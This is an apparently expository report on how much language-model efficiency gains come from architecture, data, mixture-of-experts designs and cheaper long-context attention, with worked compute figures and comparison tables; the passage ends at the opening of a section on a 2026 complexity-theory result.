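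The error arose because the 2020 experiments used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and gave every model the same warm-up period, in which training steps start small. According to Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), it went uncorrected for two years, probably because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs. The correction is a clear example of a gain that depends on scale and required no change to the network.

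### Why the rate depends on the starting point

Scale-dependent gains also make it hard to measure how fast algorithms are improving. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers of the same design, each with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the series appears to improve by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. But every model in the series has the same twofold advantage over ordinary transformers, so the yearly improvement against that baseline is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the second reflects the fact that the developer has discovered nothing new since the series began.

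Ho and colleagues' study compared ever-larger transformers with older designs, so it counted the growing benefit of one invention as a series of new ones. Byrnes thinks this accounts for most of the progress implied by the study's eight-month halving time.

Economists usually write capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising A further does nothing until T also rises. The paper calls Gundlach and colleagues' experiments conclusive proof that the simpler model is wrong, which is too strong a claim for one set of experiments on very small LSTMs. The alternative does show, however, how progress that looks algorithmic could stop when compute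 stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone who trained models at a constant 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only a factor of about 20 from all the algorithmic progress up to 2023.

### Data against model recipes

None of these studies of language models measured the effect of data directly. In 2026, two researchers ran an experiment to do so. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public collection of training text and one published model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimiser, schedule and other training settings. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The text collections ran from OpenWebText, which consists of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the wider web.

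They trained all 49 combinations at one compute budget and studied how performance grew across five budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every model used the same tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens. For each recipe and collection, they looked for the best division of compute between parameters and tokens, so the Chinchilla correction does not affect the results. Losses on different collections are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

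At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and switching from the 2019 model recipe to the 2025 one gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, the model recipe accounts for about a third of the total gain. Architecture's share is smaller, because the recipe also includes better optimisers, schedules and starting values for the parameters.

The researchers describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But the compute savings don't multiply: they estimate a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44. The separate figures may therefore overstate what each change added to real models, much as in the component tests of Gundlach and colleagues.

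Some of the results also show how noisy the method is. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks test little of that material. The NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2 at the largest budget even though it reached a lower loss. The researchers trained each of the 49 combinations only once and tuned little apart from the learning rate.

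They warn against concluding that architecture was unimportant, because they think its main contribution was to make much larger training runs possible. Training becomes unstable or runs out of memory as models, passages and groups of processors grow, and much of the work on architecture has gone into preventing this. A change that prevents these problems might save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP and still be necessary at 10²⁵. The experiment also left out mixture of experts, more efficient forms of attention for long texts, and designs that make a finished model more efficient to run.

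This argument is plausible, but it makes architecture's contribution very hard to quantify. If a large run would have failed without a certain change, the compute multiplier at that scale is undefined. It is also unclear whether every such change was necessary, since developers might have found other ways to keep training stable.

The benefit of carefully chosen data may shrink as models get larger. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can train on poorer text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was limited, but with enough compute the best choice was not to filter at all.

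### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition with fixed training text, provides further evidence. Entrants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight GPUs, using no more than about 124 million active parameters. The starting point is a modern copy of the smallest GPT-2. Every record comes with a full description of the model and its training.

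Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), estimated that the entrants' improvements produced a roughly 30-fold saving, or 1.61-fold a year. Nearly all of it came from doing less arithmetic, and faster software contributed only a factor of about 1.1 after 2024. Architecture was the largest category of improvement, but here it covers changes such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, since the competition has produced nothing as different from the transformer as the transformer was from the LSTM.

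That finding deserves some caution, because Gundlach had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assign each record to a single category, even where the entrants had changed several things at once, and then spot-checked the results. AI models also estimated the FLOP for each record. The yearly rate also depends on the dates chosen. Gundlach spreads the gain over seven years, from the release of GPT-2 in 2019, although the competition began only in 2024. That makes sense for improvements other researchers had discovered before the competition, but not for those the entrants invented. Spread over two years, the same gain would be more than fivefold a year.

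Gundlach notes that the speedrun's rate of 1.61 times a year is close to the 1.58 that the earlier component study implies for models of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 1.58 covers 2012 to 2023 and the speedrun excludes the switch to the transformer. Forethought points out that almost all of the component study's estimate comes from that switch. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the component study predicts a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77 times. Gundlach suspects that the component study missed some innovations and that some of the speedrun's tricks work only in the competition. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has warned that some of them are unlikely to work in larger models, although gains were similar on a track for models of about 350 million parameters.

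### Why the estimates disagree

Byrnes tried to combine the published evidence, and estimates that improvements to the core learning method, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have increased efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That is roughly a factor of 3 for mixture of experts, multiplied by 1.5 for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested and 2 for anything they missed. The estimate includes optimisers, so it is closer to an upper limit for architecture than a direct estimate. But Byrnes puts the changes that made long texts practical to process in a separate category, without a number, and many of those are architectural.

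As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2. The reduction could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient software and 8 from better data, but many other combinations would also give 600. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, presents the split as an illustration.

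| Estimate | Model improvements | Data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, to 2023 | 2.6 | Not tested | Loss |
| Recipes and datasets, 2019–2025 | 3.7 | 12.0 | Ten benchmarks |
| Gundlach on the speedrun, 2019–2026 | About 30 | Held fixed | Loss |
| Byrnes, since 2018 | Under 10 | About 8 in one example | Judgement |

People with inside knowledge of the newest models often give higher figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the compute needed was falling about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, loses efficiency because they are harder to coordinate, and then recovers it through better programming, an engineer may see a 1.5-fold improvement where an outsider sees only a larger computer. The leading companies may also have unpublished methods, which none of the estimates in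 the table would include.

The argument that data matters most relies largely on benchmark performance. Epoch AI discusses a researcher's observation that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Over that period, developers moved from lightly filtered web pages to text written or selected to teach the skills they wanted, and spent billions of dollars on this text. Because such data can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss, studies based on loss tend to find a smaller role for data than studies based on benchmarks.

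*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its experiments, changing the architecture or optimiser shifted the loss on all tokens by roughly the same amount, while changing the training data could lower the loss on some tokens relative to others. Scores on a benchmark that depends on those tokens would then rise substantially, even if the average loss hardly changed.

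Researchers also differ on what they count as "data". A copy of the smallest GPT-2 trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, reached the original's score on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the tokens. But the original was trained on a small collection repeated many times, while the copy was trained on new text throughout. Gundlach thinks that, for a collection of a given size, the quality of the text accounted for only a factor of 2 to 4, and that the rest of the gain came from using enough text and not repeating it. One researcher could count the rest as progress in data and another as progress in training methods, but neither would count it as progress in architecture.

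Scale is the hardest difference to resolve, because all the controlled comparisons in the table used small models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests Canon layers, an addition to the transformer that passes information between neighbouring tokens, at a more realistic size. With these layers and improved training data, a model of 8 billion parameters matched Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size using about one-fifteenth of the training compute, measured as parameters times tokens. Most of the layers' benefits did not appear in models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, each of those smaller runs took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly 80 times the largest compute budget in the comparison of recipes and datasets. The result doesn't separate the effect of the layers from that of the data, but it suggests that comparisons at 10¹⁹ FLOP could miss architectural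 gains that matter in larger models.

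## How much compute does a mixture of experts save?

A mixture of experts can cut the compute needed to train a large model several-fold, but published estimates of the saving range from about 2-fold to about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest figure when they added up past progress, so the choice of estimate affects how much of that progress is attributed to architecture. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in memory use, because the studies that report the largest savings also let the mixture of experts store many more parameters than the ordinary model it is compared with.

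### How the router chooses experts

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has attention followed by a feed-forward network. Researchers call such a model dense because every token uses every parameter. A mixture of experts keeps the attention but replaces most of the feed-forward networks with sets of smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token.

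The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) describes a typical version in its technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3. Let u be a token's list of numbers when it reaches the experts. For each expert i, the router stores a list eᵢ of the same length and computes a score:

sᵢ = σ(u · eᵢ)

The dot stands for the same comparison of two lists that attention uses, and σ is the function from the LSTM's gates, so each score lies between 0 and 1. The router keeps the K experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

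gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of the K highest scores)

Only the chosen experts process the token. The layer then adds up their outputs:

output = u + F₀(u) + Σ gᵢ Fᵢ(u)

Here Fᵢ is expert i's calculation, and the sum runs over the K chosen experts. F₀ is a shared expert that processes every token. If K were 2 and the highest scores were 0.9 and 0.6, the two experts would get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In DeepSeek-V3, the router chooses 8 experts out of 256.

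The router has to spread tokens fairly evenly. An expert that gets many tokens early on learns faster, so the router sends it even more, while experts that get few tokens learn almost nothing and waste memory. Developers also place experts on different GPUs, and the whole group waits for the busiest one. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bonus, which the router uses when it picks experts but not when it weights their outputs. After each training step, the program lowers the bonus of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises that of underloaded ones by the same amount.

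Fixed-size corrections of this kind don't always work. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, early training runs of the open model Trinity Large failed because the load on its 256 experts kept oscillating and some experts fell out of use. Its developers made each correction proportional to the imbalance, and training became stable. They introduced five other changes at the same time, so the proportional corrections may not be the only reason it did.

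### Training cost and memory in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Each expert has three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, or about 44 million parameters. Each of 58 layers has 257 experts, including a shared one, so the experts hold about 656 billion parameters. A token passes through nine experts per layer, which use 23 billion parameters across all 58 layers. The other 14 billion active parameters are in attention and the rest of the model.

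Training compute depends on the active parameters. For 14.8 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about half the figure for Apertus 70B, a dense model with roughly a tenth as many parameters. A dense model of 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much compute to train on the same text.

The memory a model needs depends on its total number of parameters. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold, while a dense model of 37 billion parameters would fit on one. Training takes far more memory. For each parameter, DeepSeek stored a high-precision copy, the gradient and two running averages for the optimiser, which together take up 12 bytes. The total is about 8 terabytes, which the company spread over 2,048 GPUs.

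The compute multiplier depends on how large a dense model has to be to match DeepSeek-V3, and only experiments can establish that. A dense model with all 671 billion parameters active would presumably outperform DeepSeek-V3, so the multiplier should be smaller than the factor of 18.

### Why the estimates range from 2 to 20

Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixtures of experts, which are hard to set up and measure at small sizes. Instead, they reviewed five earlier comparisons and estimated that the design reduces compute by at most a factor of 2. One comparison, on image models, found a factor slightly below 2, another found much less, and a third found larger gains but did not hold compute equal. The estimate is cautious, and the evidence behind it is mixed and mostly about older designs.

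Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group, on budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They predicted a compute saving of just over 7 times at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. They then tested the prediction on one pair of models, each trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts had 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the mixture of experts averaged slightly higher across a broad set of benchmarks, at 45.5 against 44.0. The mixture of experts was 16 points ahead on one programming test but 12 points behind on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

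Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) give the highest estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They fitted a scaling law to over 100 training runs and concluded that the best mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, fewer than 0.1 billion of them active, and they trained on at most 130 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, no run took more than about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 20-fold figure therefore extrapolates slightly beyond their runs for the mixture of experts, and much further for the dense model, which would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

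The figures of 7 and 20 are further apart than they look, because they refer to different compute budgets. At 10²⁰ FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a saving of only about 4.5 times.

Part of this gap comes from how many parameters each design has beyond those it uses for a given token. Krajewski and colleagues gave the expert layers 64 times as many parameters as a token uses, whereas the ratio in Tian and colleagues' basic design was about 32. Neither study matched the mixture of experts and the dense model on total parameters. According to the formulas Krajewski and colleagues fitted, a mixture of experts trained with 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP has 1 billion active parameters and 43 billion in total, while the dense model that matches it has about 4 billion.

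| Estimate | Saving | At a budget of | Total parameters compared with the matching dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | At most 2 | Any | Varies between the studies they reviewed |
| Tian and colleagues | 7 | 10²² FLOP | 3 times as many |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 | 10²⁰ FLOP | About 11 times as many |

A developer with plenty of memory and little compute might accept either trade-off. For a developer short of memory, the table overstates the savings. Some advantage probably remains even then, since Tian and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which mixtures of experts could beat dense models under a limit on memory or total parameters.

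The two studies also differ in tuning. Tian and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text in each training step) separately for each budget and kind of model. At large budgets, mixtures of experts needed bigger batches, because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch. According to Tian and colleagues, the earlier study used the same settings throughout, which could have put some of its models at a disadvantage.

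The studies also seem to disagree about expert size, mostly because they use different scales to measure how finely a model divides its experts. Krajewski and colleagues found that splitting experts into smaller ones kept lowering the loss, while Tian and colleagues found that splitting helped up to a point and then did harm. A value of 16 in the earlier study corresponds to 8 in the later one, where the best range was 8 to 12, so the earlier experiments mostly stopped before smaller experts would have begun to hurt.

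The estimate of 7 is the better supported of the two large estimates because it is based on more careful tuning and a direct test near the budget in question. However, a single pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Does the saving grow with compute?

Both studies found that the saving grows with compute. With the coefficients that Tian and colleagues published, it grows by a factor of about 1.26 for each tenfold increase in compute, for the design in their prediction. Krajewski and colleagues expect it to rise from 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP to over 40 times beyond 10²⁵, or by a factor of about 1.15 for each tenfold increase. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew much faster in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase.

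An influential 2022 study by Aidan Clark and colleagues had found instead that the advantage of mixtures of experts shrinks as models grow, and its formula implied that dense models would eventually outperform them. But Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Mixtures of experts learn more slowly at first and need more text, so a fixed amount of data leaves large ones undertrained. In the test by Tian and colleagues, too, the dense model was ahead early, and the mixture of experts caught up only late in training.

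In a more recent theoretical objection, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents for mixtures of experts as for dense models when model size is measured in active parameters. Adding experts then mainly changes the constants in the scaling law, so the saving would be roughly the same at every compute budget. The saving could still grow in practice if developers used more experts in larger models. However, Tian and colleagues saw it grow even when the share of active experts stayed fixed, so theory and experiment do not fully agree.

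If the saving does grow, Gundlach and colleagues' account of past progress needs correcting, because it treats the mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought argues that this understates how much of the progress depended on scale. Using a sevenfold gain instead would raise the total from 3,360-fold to about 12,000-fold, and the mixture of experts would account for about a fifth of that on a logarithmic scale. Counting it as scale-dependent, along with the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction, would raise the scale-dependent share of the total from 88% to about 97%. The claim that only those two changes depended on scale would then be wrong, but the broader argument that progress depended on growing compute would be stronger.

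The correction may not belong in a tally that stops in 2023, because the designs behind the higher estimates came later. Gundlach and colleagues also make this point, and they accept that newer ways of scaling experts may depend on compute. For progress up to the present, a figure well above 2 seems more realistic.

DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check at a much larger scale. Tian and colleagues' formula, extended far beyond their data, predicts a saving of about 12 times for this model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that it used 10 times less compute than Llama 3, the next best open model. The two numbers are close, but Epoch AI also credits a compressed form of attention and training the model to predict more than one token ahead. The training data differed too, so the whole factor of 10 can't be attributed to the mixture of experts.

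### Costs that FLOP leave out

All these estimates count only arithmetic, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this misses some real overhead. Besides memory, the main overhead is communication. Because the experts sit on different GPUs, each token's data has to travel to the chosen experts and back in every layer. In DeepSeek-V3's training, this would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by computing on one batch of text while moving the data for another. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Even so, communication occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU.

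Running the model also favours large operators. DeepSeek's smallest installation for generating text uses 320 GPUs, each holding one expert from each layer. 64 of the GPUs hold the shared expert and spare copies of the busiest experts, and DeepSeek periodically updates which experts it copies. A company with few users would struggle to keep such a system busy.

At every FLOP budget that Tian and colleagues tested, the lowest loss came from the sparsest model, meaning the one that used the smallest share of its experts at a time (about 0.8%). That comparison counts only FLOP, but every extra expert also takes up memory, so a developer who has to pay for that memory may do better with a less sparse model. The quality gains may also shrink as experts are added. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that the benefits of sparsity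 fall sharply beyond 256 experts.

A mixture of experts can also be harder to fine-tune, that is, to train further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. DeepSeek-V3 activates 8 of its 256 experts for each token, so the average expert processes one token in 32. With a fine-tuning set of a million tokens, the average expert would have only about 31,000 to train on in each pass, and uneven routing would leave some experts with far fewer.

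### How sparse are the leading open models?

Developers have nevertheless kept making their models sparser. DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, keep the same basic expert design as V3, according to their model card (DeepSeek, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026) gives their sizes.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
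|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| Trinity Large | About 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

The share of experts in use can be even smaller than the share of parameters in use, because attention and other shared parts are always active. Trinity Large uses 4 of its 256 experts for each token, or 1.6%. From V3 to V4-Pro, DeepSeek increased the total number of parameters by a factor of 2.4 but the active number by a factor of only 1.3, so the memory the model needs grew much more than the compute per token.

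## Can attention be made cheaper on long texts?

A mixture of experts reduces the computation in the feed-forward part of each layer, but not in attention. Comparing tokens with one another, as attention does, takes little of the total arithmetic on short texts but most of it on texts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Developers can now skip most of this work, but for each token the leading method still quickly checks every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. One start-up claims to have removed that check too.

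### Where the quadratic cost comes from

When an attention layer reaches the token at position t, it compares that token's query with t keys and then adds up t weighted values. In a standard layer the keys of all the parallel calculations, or heads, together have d entries per token, where d is the layer's width, and so do the values. At one multiplication and one addition per entry, the comparisons take 2td FLOP and the weighted sum another 2td. Over a text of n tokens the total is

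4d(1 + 2 + … + n) ≈ 2dn²

so a text twice as long needs four times as much of this arithmetic.

The rest of the layer uses the same amount of compute at every position. A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, of which 4d² produce the queries, keys, values and output of attention and 8d² belong to the feed-forward network. At 2 FLOP per parameter, that makes 24d² FLOP per token. The 4td FLOP used to attend to earlier tokens reach 24d² when t = 6d, which is token 24,576 for a width of 4,096.

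| Position in the text | Attention arithmetic relative to the rest (d = 4,096) | Most that cheaper attention could save |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 24,576 | 1 | 50% |
| 128,000 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 41 | 98% |

These figures are for a single token. The average token is halfway through the text, so over a whole text the two amounts of computation are equal at a length of 12d, or about 49,000 tokens. In a mixture of experts, they are equal at a shorter length than in a dense model of the same width if the active experts do less arithmetic than the feed-forward network they replace.

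A compute multiplier for more efficient attention is hard to interpret without the text length it applies to. Apertus 70B trained mostly on short passages, so removing attention's comparisons between tokens would have saved very little compute. The same change would greatly reduce the compute needed to read a large code base in one pass.

### The memory for keys and values

Long texts also take up memory. To generate each new token, a model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the size of this cache under several designs, using the settings of the open model Olmo 3 and a text of 32,768 tokens.

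| Kind of attention | What one layer stores | Memory per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Keys and values for 32 heads | 512 MiB |
| Grouped-query | Keys and values for 8 heads | 128 MiB |
| Grouped-query with a sliding window | The same, for the last 4,096 tokens only | 16 MiB |

For each token, an attention layer with 32 heads stores a key and a value of 128 entries per head. At 2 bytes per entry, a text of 32,768 tokens takes up 512 MiB in each layer. A model with 32 such layers would need 16 GiB for that one text, more than the 13 GiB that 7 billion parameters occupy at the same precision. The processor also has to read all of this stored data for each token it generates. A recurrent layer of the kind Merrill and colleagues use needs about 1 MiB, however long the text is.

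In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values but keep their own queries. With four heads per group, the keys and values take a quarter of the memory. Latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, stores one short list of numbers per token and reconstructs every head's keys and values from it. In DeepSeek-V3 this list has 576 numbers, whereas full attention with the same 128 heads would store 32,768.

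Neither method removes the quadratic cost, because each query still has to be compared with every earlier token. A sliding window removes it by letting each token attend only to the most recent few thousand tokens, but the layer then has no direct access to anything earlier. Olmo 3 uses sliding windows in three-quarters of its layers and full attention in the rest. Its score on RULER, a benchmark for retrieval from long inputs, drops from 95.8 at 4,000 tokens to 70.9 at 64,000. Models with full attention in every layer can also get worse on long inputs, so the windows may not be the cause.

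### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention chooses tokens

A fixed window discards old tokens whether or not they matter. DeepSeek's alternative is to select which earlier tokens each new token attends to. According to DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), this was the model's only architectural change from its predecessor, and the company added it by training the existing model further. For each new token, a layer does three things.

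First, a small component called the indexer gives every earlier token s a score:

score(s) = Σ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

The indexer stores a short key kₛ for each token s. Each indexer head j has its own query qⱼ and weight wⱼ, both computed from the new token. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If two heads had query-key products of 3 and −1 and weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the score would be 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5. Second, the layer picks the tokens with the highest scores, 2,048 of them in the version that *LiteTopK* (2026) describes. Third, it runs ordinary attention on those tokens alone.

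The indexer has to learn which parts of the text the main attention would give the most weight. *IndexCache* (2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, shorter stage, attention still covers the whole text, and only the indexer is trained, learning to reproduce the attention weights. In the second, longer stage, attention covers only the parts the indexer selects, and the whole model is trained to adapt to this.

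Attention itself now takes the same amount of computation for every token once the text is longer than 2,048 tokens. At token 128,000, it covers about 1/62 of the tokens it did before. But the indexer still scores all 128,000, so its computation over a whole text grows quadratically. The indexer needs less computation per token than attention because it uses short lists, few heads and 8-bit numbers, and *IndexCache* puts the difference at about an order of magnitude. Suppose that scoring a token takes a tenth as much computation as attending to it. At token 128,000, the layer then does as much work as if it attended to 12,800 + 2,048 = 14,848 tokens, which is 8.6 times less than before. The saving is only 1.7 times at token 4,096 and rises to 9.8 times at token 1,000,000, but it never reaches 10. On that assumption, DeepSeek's method greatly reduces the computation needed for long texts,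 but that computation still grows quadratically with length.

Recent work tries to reduce the time spent on indexing. When a model generates text after a long input, the indexer takes most of the time, rather than the attention that follows, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). Attention also has to wait until the selection is complete. *Multi-layer Indexer* lets a layer use the selection from an earlier indexer, so selection and attention can overlap. *IndexCache* reuses selections across layers, and *LiteTopK* combines scoring and selection in one piece of hardware code, which avoids writing all the scores to memory and reading them back. These changes reduce the number of indexers or the time spent waiting for them, but each indexer that runs still scans the whole text.

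The method doesn't shrink the KV cache either, because it might choose any token later. On the machine used in *Multi-layer Indexer*, memory limited the model to six texts of 128,000 tokens at once, or two of 195,000.

Selection could also harm quality. If the indexer misses an important token, that layer can't use it, and a question that depends on tens of thousands of tokens at once may not be answerable from only 2,048. The best evidence that these losses are tolerable is that developers keep adopting the method. *LiteTopK* names it as the foundation of DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4, and the Chinese company Z.ai uses it in GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. Adoption is weaker evidence that nothing is lost, since a developer might accept a slightly worse model that is much cheaper to run.

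### Subquadratic's claim of linear cost

The start-up Subquadratic says it has also removed the quadratic step. It launched in May 2026 with $25 million in seed funding and a model called SubQ, which it said could take in 12 million tokens at about a fifth of the cost of leading models (Harvey, 2026, *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks*). The company says that its attention selects tokens by their content, as DeepSeek's does, but that computation and memory grow only in proportion to the text's length. That requires finding the relevant tokens without scoring each one. A program could, for example, sort the keys into groups in advance and search only the most promising groups, but it might miss a relevant token whose key was in another group.

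Subquadratic's model card for SubQ-1.1-Small reports 64.5 times fewer attention FLOP than full attention at a million tokens. This figure alone can't establish that attention compute grows linearly with text length, because a quadratic method could produce the same figure if its indexer used little enough compute. If the growth is linear, the reduction should increase in proportion to length, to about 129 times at 2 million tokens and more than 770 times at 12 million. Measurements at several lengths would show whether it does.

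Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* also reports that the model reads a million-token prompt 56.2 times faster than it would with dense attention. This speedup is probably for the attention step alone. In a standard layer of width 4,096, cutting attention FLOP by a factor of 64.5 would reduce the layer's total arithmetic on such a prompt by a factor of only about 16, because every token still has to pass through the feed-forward network and the layer's other parameters.

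The evidence on quality is better, though most of it is the company's own. SubQ-1.1-Small scored 99.12% on RULER. On MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find and combine several pieces of information in a long text, Subquadratic reports 83 for a research model and 65.9 for the production model, and describes the production score as verified by a third party. The same page lists 74 for GPT-5.5, 32.2 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 26.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The verified score is therefore good but below GPT-5.5's, and the research model's higher score is unverified. Noqta (2026) points out that the 12-million-token input also belongs to the research model, while the product accepts one million. Even a verified MRCR score measures only quality, and the company's main claim is about cost.

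Subquadratic did not train SubQ from scratch. Soon after the launch, the AI engineer Will Depue argued that it was "almost surely a sparse-attention finetune of Kimi or DeepSeek", two families of open Chinese models. The company's chief technology officer then confirmed that it builds on open-source models, according to Codersera's *SubQ Explained* (2026), citing a DataCamp report. This doesn't count against the efficiency claim, since DeepSeek also added its sparse attention to a finished model. But SubQ inherited much of its ability from a model that someone else had trained, so its results can't show whether a model trained with linear selection from the beginning would learn as well, or how much training compute that would save.

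### Why theorists expect exact attention to stay quadratic

The orthogonal vectors problem gives a mathematical reason to doubt that anyone can make attention much faster without changing its output. The problem is to decide, given two lists of n vectors made of zeros and ones, whether there is a pair, one from each list, that never has a 1 in the same place. The obvious method checks all n² pairs. According to the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no algorithm can solve the problem in n^1.99 steps, or in n to any other fixed power below 2, once the number of entries in each vector is a large enough multiple of log n.

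Fast attention would disprove this conjecture. If a is a vector from the first list, b is a vector from the second, and b̄ is b with its zeros and ones swapped, then the product a · b̄ counts the places where a has a 1 and b has a 0. This count equals the total number of 1s in a exactly when a and b are orthogonal. So a has an orthogonal partner exactly when its highest score against all the swapped vectors equals its number of 1s.

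*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows how a single run of attention finds the highest score for every a. The swapped vectors serve as both keys and values, and the queries are the vectors a multiplied by a large number β. The dot product of a with its attention output is then an average of its scores, weighted heavily towards the highest. This average falls short of the highest score by at most (ln n)/β. If β is 8 log₂(n + 1), rounded up to a multiple of 8, the shortfall is at most one-eighth. Scores are whole numbers, so rounding gives the exact highest score even if the attention output contains small errors. An algorithm that computed attention in n^1.99 steps would therefore solve the orthogonal vectors problem in about the same time.

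Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved a quadratic lower bound of this kind in 2023, for exact attention and for close approximations, when each query and key has many more than log n entries. In the same year, Josh Alman and Zhao Song found that an algorithm can approximate attention in almost linear time if the values of those entries stay well below √(log n), which keeps the attention weights fairly even. If the values can reach about that size, attention can concentrate on a few tokens, and the quadratic bound applies. Attention is useful largely because it can pick out a few relevant tokens, so the faster algorithm may not help much.

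The conjecture also limits replacements for attention. A layer of full attention can do most of the computation needed to find an orthogonal pair in a long input. If the conjecture is true, a model whose total computation grows only linearly with input length must fail at this task on some long inputs, however well it is trained. Few real questions require comparing everything with everything, and searching a text for one fact takes only n comparisons. A model could therefore score well on tests that hide a few facts in a long text and still have this kind of weakness.

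### The refutation of October 2026

These bounds were stated under a different assumption, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the v variables in a logical formula made of clauses can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Under SETH, as clauses get longer, no algorithm stays much better than trying all 2^v settings.

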